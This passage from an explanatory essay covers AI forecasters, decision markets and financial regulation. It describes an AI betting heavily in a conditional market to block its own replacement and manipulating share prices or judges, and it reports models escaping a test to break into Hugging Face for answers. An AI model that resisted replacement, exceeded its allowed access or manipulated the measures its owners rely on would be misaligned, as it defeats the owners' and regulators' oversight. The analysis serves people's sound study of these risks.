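*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) shows that using two forecasters can remove the incentive to steer owners towards the more predictable plan. Each forecaster's score is its own accuracy minus the other's, so the two scores add up to zero. A more predictable plan would help both equally and give neither an advantage. For each plan, the owners consider only the more favourable of the two forecasts. If one forecaster gives A a 20% chance and the honest one gives it 50%, the owners still choose A, and the dishonest forecaster loses 0.22 points on average. If one exaggerates B's chances to 60%, the owners choose B, and the honest forecaster gains 0.25 points on average.

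Hudson proves that in every equilibrium of this game, the owners choose the plan they most prefer. The forecasts for that plan are honest, but the forecasts for rejected plans may not be. Any rule that achieves this without building in the owners' preferences must be zero-sum, so incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident.

The proofs assume that the forecasters know the true probabilities and care only about their scores. A forecaster that also gained from a higher share price could accept a worse score to get its favourite plan chosen. The owners must also describe each plan fully, or the forecasts may influence whatever the descriptions leave unspecified. If two copies of one model share a mistake, both score zero, so the competition doesn't reveal the mistake.

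Hudson tested the idea in a small simulation with eight possible actions and eight outcomes. Models trained only for accuracy learned to influence the decision-maker's choice. Their forecasts of all the actions became less accurate, and the decision-maker stopped benefiting from further training. Zero-sum training prevented this, and it also corrected models that had already learned to influence the choice. The simulation had no share price to manipulate, and forecasts could be scored quickly. If the pump maker's owners wanted a forecast of a plan's effect on cash over the next ten years, they would have to wait ten years to score it.

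### Decision markets

Robin Hanson has proposed using markets to choose between policies, a system he calls futarchy. People vote on a measure of success, and traders bet on which policy will raise it.

The pump maker's owners could use such a market to decide whether to replace their AI. They would open two markets in a contract that pays the company's share price two years from now. Trades in the first market are cancelled and refunded if the owners keep the AI, and trades in the second if they replace it. If the contract costs $18 in the first market and $12 in the second, they replace the AI. The ordinary share price is a less clear guide because it already includes the chance that they will replace it.

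Conditional prices can mistake correlation for cause. Suppose the company will be worth $24 a share if demand for pumps is strong and $12 if it is weak, and that replacing the AI would add $2 in either case. Strong and weak demand are equally likely, but traders think the owners have an 80% chance of replacing the AI if demand is weak and only 20% if it is strong. Their best estimates are then

if replaced: 0.8 × 14 + 0.2 × 26 = $16.40

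if kept: 0.2 × 12 + 0.8 × 24 = $21.60

The prices favour keeping the AI by $5.20, although replacing it would always help. Replacement has become a sign of weak demand.

One reply is that the owners should bind themselves to follow the prices as soon as trading closes, so that their decision reveals nothing traders don't already know. This fails if traders expect the owners to overrule the market. Another reply is that the owners should sometimes decide by lottery. Hudson cites a 2011 result by Yiling Chen and colleagues that a decision-maker can get accurate conditional forecasts by giving every option some chance of being chosen. But owners may refuse to risk a terrible option, and the smaller its chance, the more data they need. Hudson shows that owners with competing forecasters can limit the lottery to options they would accept.

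Refunds also let an AI that controls enough money block its own replacement. It can bet heavily that replacing it would be a disaster. The price in that market falls, the owners keep the AI, and the AI gets all its money back to use against the next proposal. Traders who disagree can buy the cheap contracts, but they too get only a refund unless they move the price far enough to change the decision. Hudson's rule of using the more favourable forecast prevents this kind of veto. Another suggestion is for investors to put money behind policies and lose some of it if the chosen policy does badly.

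Any market of this kind can also reward people for causing what they have bet on. A contract that costs 5 cents and pays $1 if a factory burns down gives an arsonist 20 times her money. The market could reduce this temptation by making her deposit another 90 cents, which she gets back whatever happens, and by lending 90 cents to whoever takes the other side. Someone who could guarantee either outcome would then only double her money. But this also reduces the reward for an honest trader who notices a neglected fire risk, and the arsonist could get around it by borrowing against her deposit.

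In March 2026 staff at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives, told exchanges to analyse rigorously how traders could manipulate contracts on events, according to Willkie's *CFTC Chair's Speech Hints at Innovation-Friendly Policies* (2026).

Even a perfect decision market would only favor the options expected to do best on the measure its owners chose. If the contracts pay out on the share price, the AI can still manipulate the price on the final day. The owners could appoint judges to decide afterwards whether the company had succeeded, but traders would then be betting on the judges' decision, and the AI would have a reason to influence the judges.

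### Laws that depend on intent

American law defines spoofing as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". Under CFTC guidance, reckless trading doesn't count as spoofing. Byrd suggests that an agent might therefore not break the rule if it learned to spoof without anyone intending it to.

Broader US rules have a similar difficulty. Rauterberg (2026), in *AI Alignment, Real Efficiency, and Financial Markets*, explains that securities law usually requires a mental state and a manipulative act, and that an advanced algorithm could have the same effect as a manipulator without clearly meeting either requirement. Hall (2026), in *Agentic AI And Securities Law*, makes the same point about Rule 10b-5, the SEC's main anti-fraud rule, whose guilty-mind test was designed for human defendants.

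If the pump maker's AI inflated the price with a month of buybacks, the owners could say they only asked for a higher share price, and the engineers could say they only built a system to follow instructions. Avraham Eisenberg publicly described his strategy at Mango Markets, but a learning agent may leave only a list of trades and millions of numbers that nobody can interpret.

Hall (2026) argues in *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets* that the law often assumes an identifiable human who made a decision, formed an intent and stayed in control. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that some of its models had escaped onto the open internet during a test of hacking skills and broken into part of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to look for the answers. The incident showed capable agents carrying out a harmful plan that nobody had given them, although it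 didn't involve market manipulation.

European Union law relies less on intent. Its Market Abuse Regulation treats trades and orders as manipulation if they give, or are likely to give, a false or misleading signal about supply, demand or price, unless the trader had legitimate reasons and followed accepted market practice. An AI's orders can therefore count as manipulation regardless of how the AI chose them. But large purchases move the price and may mislead somebody, so regulators still have to decide which reasons are legitimate, and an AI can give a plausible reason for almost any trade.

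Brunnermeier suggests that liability for AI traders that collude without communicating could be based on outcomes, with the firms having to prove their innocence. This would give a company good reason to test its AI before using it. It could also punish firms for price movements they didn't cause, especially if nobody can explain how the agents interacted.

### What supervisors can do

Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in her June 2026 speech *Agents of change* that existing rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" (Breeden, 2026). Seers (2026) reported this as a possible change of approach, after the Bank had insisted for years that existing frameworks were sufficient. Breeden said that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. She doubted that a human could realistically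 check everything an agent did. The Bank was experimenting with simulated markets to learn which designs make agents follow one another. Such work could also explore whether agents' goals could include public policy aims and whether markets need an emergency stop for faulty AI.

Brunnermeier is sceptical about emergency stops. Computer programs supply most of the liquidity in many markets, so switching them off could leave investors unable to sell or protect themselves. Even a temporary trading halt gives AI traders another rule to exploit. If trading stops when a price falls by 10%, an AI could push a price that has already fallen 9% down to the limit to trap its rivals, then prepare for trading to resume. He would keep a separate market for slow, simple orders, so people could still trade if the AI market failed. He also prefers blunt rules, because a finely tuned rule gives a clever trader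 more to exploit, though blunt rules also restrict harmless trading.

He also suggests designing AI systems to treat their stated goal as incomplete evidence of what people want. An AI with a share price target would then have a reason to ask before doing something its owners might dislike. This is probably the most attractive idea in principle, but it depends on training the AI to treat its goal this way, and on the owners' wishes being clear enough for it to learn.

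American regulators have been less specific. Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance* reported in October that the CFTC's chairman, Michael Selig, had promised a "grounded" approach to AI agents in finance and asked the industry for advice. Supervisors are also starting to use AI. *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision* (Davis, 2026) reported in December that agencies were using it to monitor communications and financial exposures.

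Rauterberg proposes a more basic change. He expects AI to push the law away from indirect signs of harm, such as a trader's state of mind, and towards the effects of trading on the real economy, including whether money reaches the companies that can use it best. Under that standard, a rumour that led the pump maker to build a useless factory would be harmful whoever started it and whatever they intended. But regulators would have to know what the company would have built without the rumour, which might take years to establish. If they relied on a quicker estimate, AI traders could learn to manipulate the estimate too.
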